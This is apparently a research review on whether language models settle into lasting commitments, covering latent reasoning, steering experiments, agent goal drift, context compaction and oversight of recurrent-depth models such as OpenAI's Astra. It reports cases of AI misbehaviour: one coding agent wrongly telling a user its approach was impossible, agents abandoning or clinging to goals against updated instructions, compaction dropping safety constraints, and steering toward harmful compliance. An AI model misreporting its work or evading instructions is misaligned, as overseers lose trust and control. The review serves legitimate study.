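The small effect of one replacement does not establish that the model restores its memory, because the old and new memories may already have been similar and the main hidden state was intact. The experiment also measured general prediction quality, not whether an answer could be changed. It does show that the model needs to keep updating its memory, so the memory is not just an early decision that the later loops preserve. A more direct test would be to write a rival answer into *S* alone and check whether the main state restores the original or adopts the new one.

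### Continuous thoughts that barely affect the answer

If changing one of Coconut's continuous thoughts doesn't change the answer, the model may have obtained the same information from the other thoughts or the original question, or it may not be using that thought.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested the last possibility by swapping continuous thoughts between unrelated questions. They fine-tuned four language models on a set of logic problems and then used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. For comparison, they also swapped written reasoning between questions:

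| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after swap | Answers changed | Accuracy with continuous thoughts, before and after swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

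If the continuous thoughts contained the reasoning for a question, replacing them with thoughts about another question should have hurt performance much more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these thoughts act largely as placeholders and that the model answers directly from the question.

In another experiment, they pushed the activations in a direction that should make a model comply with harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, this succeeded in 50% of cases when they changed the written reasoning but in only 5% when they changed the continuous thoughts. The comparison is somewhat unequal because there were only five continuous thoughts, while written reasoning usually contains many more tokens.

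Neither result shows that continuous thoughts are useless on every task. Many MMLU questions test knowledge that a model can recall without multi-step reasoning, and the models had learned to use continuous thoughts on very different problems. Written reasoning may also state the answer, so swapping it can direct the model to a particular wrong option. But if a model's answers don't depend on its continuous thoughts, it will appear to resist any change to them, so researchers need to rule this out before looking for attractors.

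Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also found in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that removing continuous thoughts often made little difference. Removing all of them changed 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with the complete sequence from another problem changed only 2.5%, while doing the same with written reasoning changed 95%. Yet small targeted edits to one early thought had more effect than removing the whole sequence. Turning that thought's vector towards a direction associated with an answer changed 21.5% of answers, and moving it in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1%.

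The model can therefore respond strongly to a thought that it normally uses very little. Similarly, in TRM, pushes guided by the known solution worked after random ones had failed. So a successful edit does not prove that the original thought carried the answer. The edit may instead have sent new information to the output through that position.

Chang and colleagues describe the sequence of thoughts as a descent towards the final answer. They trained a function to assign a lower "energy" to each successive thought, and the energy decreased at every step in 99% of sequences. This is weak evidence of an attractor, because the training rewarded the decrease. A function that only detected how far the model had progressed could produce the same decrease. To test for attraction, researchers would have to disturb the thoughts and see whether later ones return to the original path.

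Some methods try to correct continuous thoughts using the difference between a stronger and a weaker model. In *Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance*, Malarkkan, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found that these corrections were sensitive to their settings, the choice of models and the wording of the question. When they restricted the corrections to directions that stayed consistent across examples, Coconut's answers to paraphrased questions agreed more often. A failed correction may therefore be due to an unreliable steering direction or to resistance in the model.

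### Early answers and late alternatives

Continuous thoughts affect a model's answer more on some tasks than on others. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut and CODI. CODI trains continuous thoughts to match the hidden states of a model using written reasoning. They set one of six thoughts to zero, let the model compute the later thoughts from the altered sequence, and counted how often its answer changed.

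On GSM8K, removing one thought changed about 10–20% of answers or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Removing a thought from the middle of the sequence often had the largest effect. Answers changed less when the underlying model was more capable.

Li and colleagues then traced how changing one thought affected later ones. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next. Continuous thoughts had more long-range connections, and in Coconut, early thoughts often directly influenced the last one. If a middle thought is missing, the model may still get the information it needs through other connections. The answer can then survive even if an altered thought has no tendency to return to its original value.

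They also stopped the models after each thought and asked for an answer. On CommonsenseQA, the models gave a correct answer within the first few thoughts for most of the questions they could solve. On GSM8K, they solved additional questions up to the sixth thought. This measure counts a question as solved once a correct answer appears, even if a later thought would have changed that answer, so it cannot show when the model commits to an answer.

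To study commitment, Li and colleagues selected yes-or-no questions that the same model answered "yes" in some runs and "no" in others. At each thought, they measured the probability of the less favoured answer. This probability is close to zero when one answer dominates and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two are equally likely.

The result depended on how they read the state. When they scored both answers in the model's normal answer format, one answer dominated from early in the sequence. When they decoded the thought separately in a fixed test context, both answers kept substantial support until a sharp drop at the last thought. The model can therefore favour one answer in its output while its hidden state still contains information that supports the other.

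This partly supports the Coconut paper's suggestion that continuous thoughts can keep several possibilities open. It also makes the moment of commitment harder to find, because two reasonable ways of decoding the same state give different times. Researchers could test whether the remaining alternative matters by pushing the state towards it at each thought and measuring how large a push is needed to change the final answer. If the state has committed by the time the output seems to, the required push should rise sharply at that point.

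## Written reasoning: when an answer stops changing

A model that writes out its reasoning is also recurrent, because every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Its state is the text so far. The model adds to this text without overwriting it, so the state keeps changing, but the answer the model would give if it stopped can stop changing. In an ordinary transformer without steering, the text also determines the hidden states, apart from rounding errors. An answer may therefore last simply because it is written down. Once the text contains "so x = 12", the model computes every later token from a text that includes it.

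### Defining commitment time

Zhang and colleagues date commitment from the point at which a model favours its eventual yes-or-no answer by a set margin and no longer switches. They measure its preference at token *t* as

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

where each probability is that of the model continuing with that answer. They set the margin at 2, which gives the preferred answer about 88% of the probability the two share.

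Zhang and colleagues mostly tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by having it fill in short templates. In one task, it decided whether the sum of four numbers was even. The answer appeared after about 43 tokens on average, and the model committed to it about 17 tokens earlier. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the template required the model to write "even" or "odd" on the line before its verdict. In a second task, which compared two sums, the model committed 31 tokens before the answer appeared. In eight runs of this task, it committed early to a wrong answer.

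Many researchers look for early answers with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from the model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it or may currently favour a different answer. Letting the model finish from an intermediate point without random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it writes the same ending again no matter how likely other answers were at that point.

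*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) shows that information can be readable from a model's hidden states even when editing those states rarely changes the answer as predicted. Probes could read the carries in addition problems from the hidden states of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. If the model relied on that information in the form the probes found, reversing a carry should have changed one digit of the answer. Swapping a learned part of the activations between pairs of problems produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at an early stage of post-training and 12.5% at the final stage. Replacing the activations of eight tokens never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

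### A sharp and often early boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured commitment by cutting off a model's reasoning after each sentence. At each cut, they added the marker that ends the model's reasoning and a phrase prompting a final answer, then recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it. They tested three models on maths, logic and science problems.

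The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most. Every run has such a sentence by definition, so the evidence for a sharp transition is the size of the rise. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the boundary, the model was often confident in a different answer that it later dropped. Separate runs on the same problem tended to pass through the same temporary answers. These were evidently not attractors, since the model left them without intervention.

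The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Much of the text after the answer had settled still looks like deliberation. Sentences opening with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it.

To test whether the later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems by up to 5 in either direction and then asked for an answer:

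| Share of numbers changed | Original answer kept, changes before the boundary | Original answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

This resembles the behaviour of the rats whose choices stopped depending on new clicks, but the experiment was biased towards finding that changes after the boundary matter less than changes before it. When the researchers changed numbers after the boundary, the model could still read the original derivation. When they changed numbers before it, they also removed everything that followed, so the model had no intact copy. Changing half of the later numbers still changed 28% of the model's answers, so the later text still affected them.

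### Early answers that disappear

Dalton interrupted the reasoning in a similar way to ask for an answer and found nearly the opposite pattern. Olmo models from three stages of post-training wrote 231 solutions to problems that involved adding two four-digit or six-digit numbers. Each model also read the solutions written by the other two.

The models could often give the right answer before any reasoning. Accuracy then fell sharply after the first few steps, stayed low or unstable through much of the solution, and rose again near the end. Dalton counts a run as committed once the answer is correct and stays correct at every later interruption. Depending on the combination of writer and reader, 0–18.8% of runs had committed by halfway through the reasoning and 0–44.4% by 80% of the way through.

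The two definitions of commitment explain some of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues compare each early answer with the model's own final answer, whether right or wrong. Dalton's definition doesn't count a model as committed if it settles early on a wrong sum. Even at the end of the reasoning, only 40–84% of Dalton's runs count as committed.

Their samples also differ. Scalena and colleagues wanted cases where the reasoning helped, so they discarded runs in which the model could answer correctly without it. This removes many cases of the kind Dalton found, in which a model starts with the right answer and then loses it.

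The tasks probably also matter. One step in a competition problem may determine the answer and leave only checking, whereas column-by-column addition produces new parts of the answer until the end. After working through two columns of 4,728 + 1,596, a model has written only the last two digits of 6,324. If it has to answer then, the partial results in the text may keep it from giving a total it could have given at once. Dalton therefore cautions against concluding that the model has forgotten the answer. The developers also trained this version of Olmo to be brief, so it may do less checking after it has finished.

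Both methods interfere with what they measure, because demanding an answer influences the text. They show what a model would say if it had to stop, which may differ from what it would conclude if it continued.

### Overriding an early lean

A model may lean towards one answer before it reasons and still end up with another. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10.

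Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle gave "walk" for 10 of 16 runs that went on to recommend walking and for five of six that went on to recommend driving. It gave "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated text, so it had no general bias towards that answer.

Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it. If so, the early lean is readable but not yet a commitment. The evidence is thin because only six runs ended in "drive" and the experiment included no intervention. The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. When the activations included the answer itself, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 if the question was open-ended. It might have been detecting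 a possible answer rather than the one the model was most likely to give.

### Steering towards another answer

According to Jo, Cox and colleagues (2026) could usually predict a model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason, and steering early along the direction they had found flipped more than half of the answers. This does not show that the activations sustain the new answer on their own, because the model may write reasoning that supports it.

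In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) steered Qwen 0.8B's choice between two documents. They gave the model a question and two documents with incompatible answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year of Ireland's independence. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the conflict. To find a steering direction, they subtracted the average activations for answers based on the first document from those for answers based on the second.

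Without steering, the model used the second document in 51.5% of 200 trials. Adding the direction raised this to 74.7% of the trials with a clear choice, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 32.2%. A random direction of the same size left the rate between 51% and 52.3%, so the effect depended on which direction was used. In Gemma 3 1B, the same approach changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction.

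The answers were short, and the steering ran from the end of the prompt into the start of each answer. In Qwen, the choice was much harder to detect before the answer began than while the model was writing it. The experiment therefore shows that steering can influence a choice as it forms, but not whether a choice that has lasted through pages of reasoning would be as easy to change.

The steering test by Zhang and colleagues was too weak to settle that question. Their strongest push along the most effective direction moved *δ* an average of 0.115 in the intended direction, but *δ* was on average about 2.58 from the point of indecision. The preferred answer flipped in only 1.6% of cases. A push that covers less than a twentieth of the distance would usually fail to flip the answer whether or not the model returned to its earlier preference.

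### Removing the direction of an answer

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried much stronger pushes. It first tracked how strongly the hidden states favoured the correct answer at each written step. Across nine models, this signal matched whether the text had already stated the answer on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the signal barely changed while the model kept writing.

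They then took *d*, the direction the model uses to score the answer's word at the output, and changed the hidden state at one layer:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d.$$

With *α* = 1, this removes the part of the state that lies along *d*. The researchers also tried 3, 5 and 10, and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. At *α* = 10, the part along *d* is reversed and nine times its original size, so the stronger settings do much more than remove the answer.

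The table shows the share of answers that switched between correct and incorrect, with the range across four layers. ProsQA contains logic problems that require planning a path through a graph, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions. The DeepSeek models are Qwen2.5 models trained further on reasoning.

| Model | MATH-500 | ProsQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7–23% | 5–8% | 0–7% |
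| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5–12% | 25–38% | 0–5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5–25% | 10–30% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 10–40% | 10–55% | 5–10% |

The highest figure, 55%, represents 11 of 20 problems. In some of those runs, the model stopped producing coherent text and repeated a fragment of the answer's name. These runs count as changed answers, although steering broke the computation rather than leading it to a different answer. In one run with a smaller model, steering did correct a wrong answer. The results are good evidence that the direction affects the output but weak evidence about how strongly an answer resists change.

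Changing the text was a gentler intervention and sometimes worked better. Li and colleagues added the words "Wait, let me verify each step" to finished reasoning and let the models write a correction. On 40 logical deduction problems, Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, so at least half of its answers changed. On another set of logic problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 65%. Evidently, an answer that would normally be final can still change after a short request to check it.

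Li and colleagues also took single steps at which the answer signal had stopped changing and replaced them with text from other problems. This changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for randomly chosen steps. Those steps apparently contributed little, but this isn't evidence of resistance, because the model may have used the rest of its reasoning without using the replacement text.

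### How much text redirects a loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much inserted text it takes to redirect a model that repeatedly receives its own output. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini continued a text for 30 steps, and each continuation was added to the transcript for the next step. Kaplanski grouped similar stretches of text into clusters, inserted a passage partway through some runs, and compared where those runs and the undisturbed runs ended.

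When the inserted text reached about 40 tokens, or two sentences, half of the disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners. But two undisturbed runs of the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The share for disturbed runs levelled off near 67%, so the inserted text added at most 32 percentage points. This text was written to look like a natural continuation, but unrelated text had little effect in the same loop, with 22–26% of runs ending in a different cluster.

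Whether a change lasted depended on how much of the transcript the loop kept. In one version, the model received only the most recent 12,000 characters, and the inserted passage usually dropped out of that window within 10 to 15 steps. After a 400-token insertion, only 36% of runs both left their original cluster immediately and were outside it at the end. About 16% ended in the cluster they had first moved to.

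When the loop kept the whole transcript, about half of the runs left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end after a 400-token insertion, and 75–80% were after a 1,500-token insertion. Inserting roughly 1,500 tokens was needed for half of the runs to end in the cluster they had first moved to. That share fell again with larger insertions, but most of the drop disappeared when Kaplanski ran the loop for another 50 steps.

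The memory rule offers a simpler explanation of these results than basins of different widths. In a loop that keeps everything, a passage inserted once remains in the input at every later step, so it acts as a sustained push. In the loop with limited memory, the push eventually ends. Demonstrating hysteresis in the full-memory loop would require deleting the passage later and checking whether the model continued in the new direction. Even then, the sentences the model wrote under the passage's influence would remain in the input.

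Kaplanski also tested loops in which each output replaces the previous text. Nearly every insertion seemed to redirect these loops because the inserted passage became the entire next state. When the model saw the passage for one step and its own output became the next state, only 12–32% of runs switched. Kaplanski treats the clusters as a practical way to group texts and does not claim they are attractors in the strict sense. The clusters also describe what a text is like, so a run could change cluster without changing its answer to any question.

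### Restored by the model or carried by the text

An answer that stays the same until the end of a chain of reasoning may be an attractor, or it may simply follow from what the model has already written. Suppose a model writes "so x = 12" and keeps that answer to the end. If 12 is an attractor, the model should return to it after someone replaces the 12 in the text with another value. If the model is only reusing the written answer, the new value should last just as well, as a push along a line attractor does.

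The test is to stop a run after its commitment boundary, replace 12 with a rival value wherever the text states it or relies on it, and let the model continue writing. If the rival value lasts, the answer depended on the text. If 12 returns, the model may have solved the problem again, so researchers should also run it on the question alone. If the commitment were self-sustaining, 12 would return more often after the edit than it appears in these fresh runs, so the test works best on problems where fresh runs are split between the two values.

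Dalton ran a similar test with ten addition problems. A partly trained and a fully trained version of Olmo could both solve all ten without written reasoning, but the partly trained version had earlier written a solution to each that ended in a wrong answer. When the models read these solutions, the partly trained version repeated the wrong answer every time. The fully trained version repeated it seven times and gave the correct answer three times. In most cases, then, the models followed the text even though they could have produced the correct answer without it. But they had to answer as soon as the faulty solution ended, so they had little opportunity to correct the error in writing.

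## Goals: models that return to their task while being steered

A model that has settled on an answer to a question should keep giving the same output, whereas a model pursuing a goal has to change its output as circumstances change. For example, an agent (a model that takes a series of actions with tools) might buy a company's shares one month and sell them the next in pursuit of the same goal. Its inputs and actions change over many steps, and only the relation between them stays the same.

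Researchers can test for a goal by disturbing the agent and checking whether its later actions serve the original goal again, but not by waiting for its hidden state to stop moving. Even if the agent returns to the goal, the test doesn't show what restored it. The instructions may still be in the prompt, the agent's earlier text may state the plan, or training may have built the goal into the weights. The goal would be the kind of internal commitment suspected in recurrent models only if it persisted in a hidden state carried from step to step.

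### Restarting under constant steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five ordinary transformers away from their task. They asked each model 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet. At every token of the answer, they added a sparse autoencoder direction for an unrelated concept to the model's activations. They set the strength separately for each concept so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model graded the responses and counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started again.

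In one run, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while steering pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

McKenzie and colleagues call this behaviour endogenous steering resistance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and about half of those restarts improved on the first attempt, for a success rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Steering directions from Wikipedia articles gave a similar success rate of 3.6%, so the result doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

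These rates cover only explicit restarts. McKenzie and colleagues also tried to count responses that drifted back to the topic without comment, but their automatic grader counted far more of these than a human did, so it is unclear how common silent recovery is.

In a separate test of ten strengths, restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength, at a rate of 2.7%. Weaker steering often left the response on topic, so there was nothing to correct, and stronger steering reduced it to repetition. A state with a basin boundary could produce the same pattern, so the peak is weak evidence for an attractor.

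The researchers also looked for features in Llama-3.3-70B that contribute to restarts. They compared the model's activity on answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26 features that differed. Setting all 26 to zero cut the restart rate by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing similarly active random features did not reduce it. The 26 features therefore play some part in restarting, though most restarts still happened without them. About half of them were no more active when the answer was off topic, so the set isn't a clean detector of off-topic text.

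Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. About half of the restarts succeeded with either prompt. Llama-3.1-8B also restarted more often after training on examples of self-correction, but its restarts were no more likely to help.

### What brings the model back

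One explanation is that the task is an attractor, a stable state that sustained steering is too weak to remove. The simplest alternative is that the model reads its own off-topic text and corrects it, as it might correct text written by anyone else.

To test this alternative, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B the opening of an off-topic response and let it continue. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in only 2–3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts less frequent and less likely to succeed.

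After restarting, the model still has to stay on topic while the steering continues. Recent on-topic text might be enough to keep it there. The researchers tested this with 447 successful restarts, scoring only the text that followed under steering:

| Text before the scored passage | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering, as long as the corrected passage | 30.4 |
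| The model's own off-topic attempt and restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that the restart activates. Selection may also contribute, because they counted a restart as successful only if the last attempt scored higher than the first. The passages in the bottom row had therefore already passed a quality test, unlike those in the other rows.

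The question also stays in the prompt, so the model can draw on it at every token. Ouro and Huginn similarly seem to recover answers by deriving them again from the question. The switching test could show whether the model returns to its task because of the prompt or because the task sustains itself. If researchers replaced the question partway through a steered response and the model still returned to the old one, something other than the prompt would have to be causing the return, though it might just be the text already written.

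### When a choice of action settles

An agent also has to turn its goal into particular actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a target square. The model reasoned in writing before each move, and the researchers cut this reasoning off at many points and made the model choose a direction.

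The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. When the text also clearly stated the decision, the preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

Okcu and colleagues found that a settled preference could still change when they added a sentence asserting that the second-choice move was correct. The sentence always switched the preference when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a steering direction to the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing the whole hidden state at those tokens with one from another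 decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The model could still attend to its earlier reasoning, so these failures don't show that the edited state returned to its original value.

The belief-action gap in the paper's title measures how far a move falls short of the best move given what the model seems to believe. It is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_s[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_s[g(T(s,a))],$$

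where *a* is the chosen move, *T*(*s*, *a*) is the situation it leads to from *s*, and *g* is the value the model seems to place on that situation. The averages run over the situations the model might believe it is in. Suppose it gives a 60% chance to a situation where only moving up is worth 1, and a 40% chance to one where only moving right is. Moving up is worth 0.6 on average and moving right 0.4, so moving right leaves a gap of 0.2.

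Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the model's position became harder to read from its hidden states. Some of that reduction may come from the estimates of *g*, which predicted 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The model rarely changed its preferred move because it had corrected a fact. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with a change in whether its reports about the grid were right.

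The model received the whole grid at every step but no record of its earlier moves. Its commitment to a move therefore lasted for one step, and any consistency in its route came from being given the same task each time. An agent can evidently pursue a goal over many steps without carrying that goal internally between steps.

### Goals under pressure

Most experiments on goal stability put pressure on the agent through the text it reads, without altering its hidden state. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimising emissions. In the hardest version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions, while messages urged it to keep seeking profit.

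Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to the original goal almost perfectly, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents were more likely to leave unsuitable shares unsold than to buy more, so some of the drift was a failure to undo earlier actions.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agents drifted because the instructions were far back in the text. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length greatly reduced drift in nearly every case. When they replaced only the agent's own messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings, which suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and an agent that copies random strings counts as having drifted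 even if it has adopted no other goal.

An agent's tendency to copy its earlier actions could explain both stability and drift. The agent will seem to keep its goal as long as those actions serve it, and to abandon it once the goal requires different actions.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the share-trading test with newer models. Nearly all kept to their goal through 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. The effect depends on the setting, since most models recovered from the same kind of history when they ranked patients in a simulated emergency room.

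Menon and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles the one-unit network's switching test. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, left the rest of the history in place, and ran 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to low emissions, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason before acting. Almost every run followed one goal or the other rather than a compromise between them.

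This looks like hysteresis because the old goal outlasted the instruction that set it. But the messages in the second phase also urged the agent to seek profit, so both the messages and the history favored the old goal. The agent could also read that history as text at every step, so the old goal could have lasted without a self-sustaining hidden state, as in Kaplanski's full-memory loops.

Training can favour some goals over others too. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents drift more readily in one direction than the other when an instruction conflicts with a value. It lists the model's own values, pressure and accumulated context as likely causes. A preference in the weights could restore the same behaviour after many disturbances, and an outside observer would find it hard to distinguish this from a goal held in a hidden state.

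### Signs of a restoring force

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that conversations have a restoring force of their own. At each turn, they measured how far a small model's word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that stayed on goal. Over conversations of about ten turns, the divergence *D* levelled off instead of growing. They then fitted the change from one turn to the next as

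$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t,$$

and took a negative *b* as the sign of a restoring force, with an equilibrium at −*a*/*b*.

A negative *b* can appear without a restoring force. When someone rolls a die repeatedly, the roll after a 6 is on average 2.5 lower, and the roll after a 1 is on average 2.5 higher. Fitting the same equation to these rolls gives *b* = −1 and an equilibrium of 3.5, although no roll affects the next. The fit to the conversations therefore supports the claim that drift does not build up, but testing for a restoring force would require disturbing a conversation and seeing whether it recovers. Reminding Llama-3.1-8B of its goal lowered the estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6, which is expected if the input largely determines the model's behaviour.

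*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence about a model's persona, the character it adopts in conversation. The paper identifies a direction in the hidden states of three models that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in a response's position along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on the previous position. But the latest message also reveals the topic of the conversation, and the model may have been in a similar position since that topic began. Predicting the position from both the latest message and the previous position would help to separate their effects.

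### When the text that carries a plan disappears

If an agent's commitment is in its text, deleting that text should weaken the commitment. Compaction provides a natural test in long-running agents. When the context window (the amount of text a model can take in) is full, compaction replaces the agent's history with something shorter. The text determines an ordinary transformer's hidden states, so those states cannot carry a plan through compaction on their own.

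In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied one such case. A coding agent running on Qwen3.8-27B had to stop stray line breaks from appearing in text copied from a terminal program. In its written reasoning, it decided to intercept the program's copy function. Its context was compacted before it had written any of the code, and it then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its original approach was impossible.

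Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction and changed only what happened to the history:

| History available to the agent | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| Everything | 15 of 15 |
| Its visible messages in full and a list of its actions, with earlier reasoning available on request | 24 of 35 |
| The same, but with no access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
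| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A shortened digest | 12 of 35 |

The agent often kept the plan even when it could not recover the reasoning that stated it, because its later messages and actions still indicated the plan. The summaries sometimes undermined the plan, and 26 of the 35 included a flat statement that it could not be done. A second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs when its context preserved the original messages and in none of 20 runs with a summary.

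Six of the 15 agents with their full history raised the kind of doubts that led agents in other runs to abandon the plan, but all six kept it. They may have done so because the earlier text still contained the reasons for dismissing those doubts. This explanation is simpler than an internal commitment resisting a challenge, which the result might suggest without the other runs for comparison.

The experiment covers one decision in one session, and the agents lost a plan rather than the user's overall request. An agent can depart from its plan and still pursue the request. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, with around a thousand model calls and several compactions, and none drifted from the task. On large projects, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but its work served the goal throughout.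 Most of the departures were useful changes, often approved after the agent had written the plan.

Other instructions may be less secure. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that compaction can silently delete safety constraints. Evaluators also have no agreed way to tell goal drift from reasonable adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026).

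### Goals held only in a hidden state

Neither these experiments nor those on Huginn, Ouro and the puzzle solvers tested a goal held only in a latent recurrent state. Tests may exist for other systems, such as game-playing agents with recurrent networks, which can carry a hidden state from one action to the next. Huginn would be a poor subject for such a test because it normally restarts its state at each new token.

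Researchers could test whether goals form attractors by using an agent that carries its hidden state between actions and has learned to pursue many different goals, so that its weights don't favour one. They could state a goal once, remove the statement and every written trace of it, and then let the agent act in changing situations. If the agent kept pursuing the goal, the goal would have to be stored in its hidden state. They could then push that state once towards a rival goal and compare the agent's later actions with those of an agent given the rival goal from the start. A return to the original goal would suggest an attractor, and a lasting switch would suggest that each goal has its own. If the agent stayed partway between the goals, that would suggest something more like the line attractor for an aggressive state in mice.

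## What stable commitments would mean for correction and oversight

People who oversee a model need to be able to see its commitments and change them. Public debate about recurrent models has mostly been about whether overseers can see these commitments, and intensified in September 2026 over a model that OpenAI was about to release.

### Recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra

On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, an anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth, the kind of looping that Huginn and Ouro use.

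OpenAI has confirmed less than this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means the number of computing steps that must run one after another before the model writes a token. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. In a post quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, would neither confirm nor deny the story. Astra therefore probably loops, but OpenAI has not said how many times.

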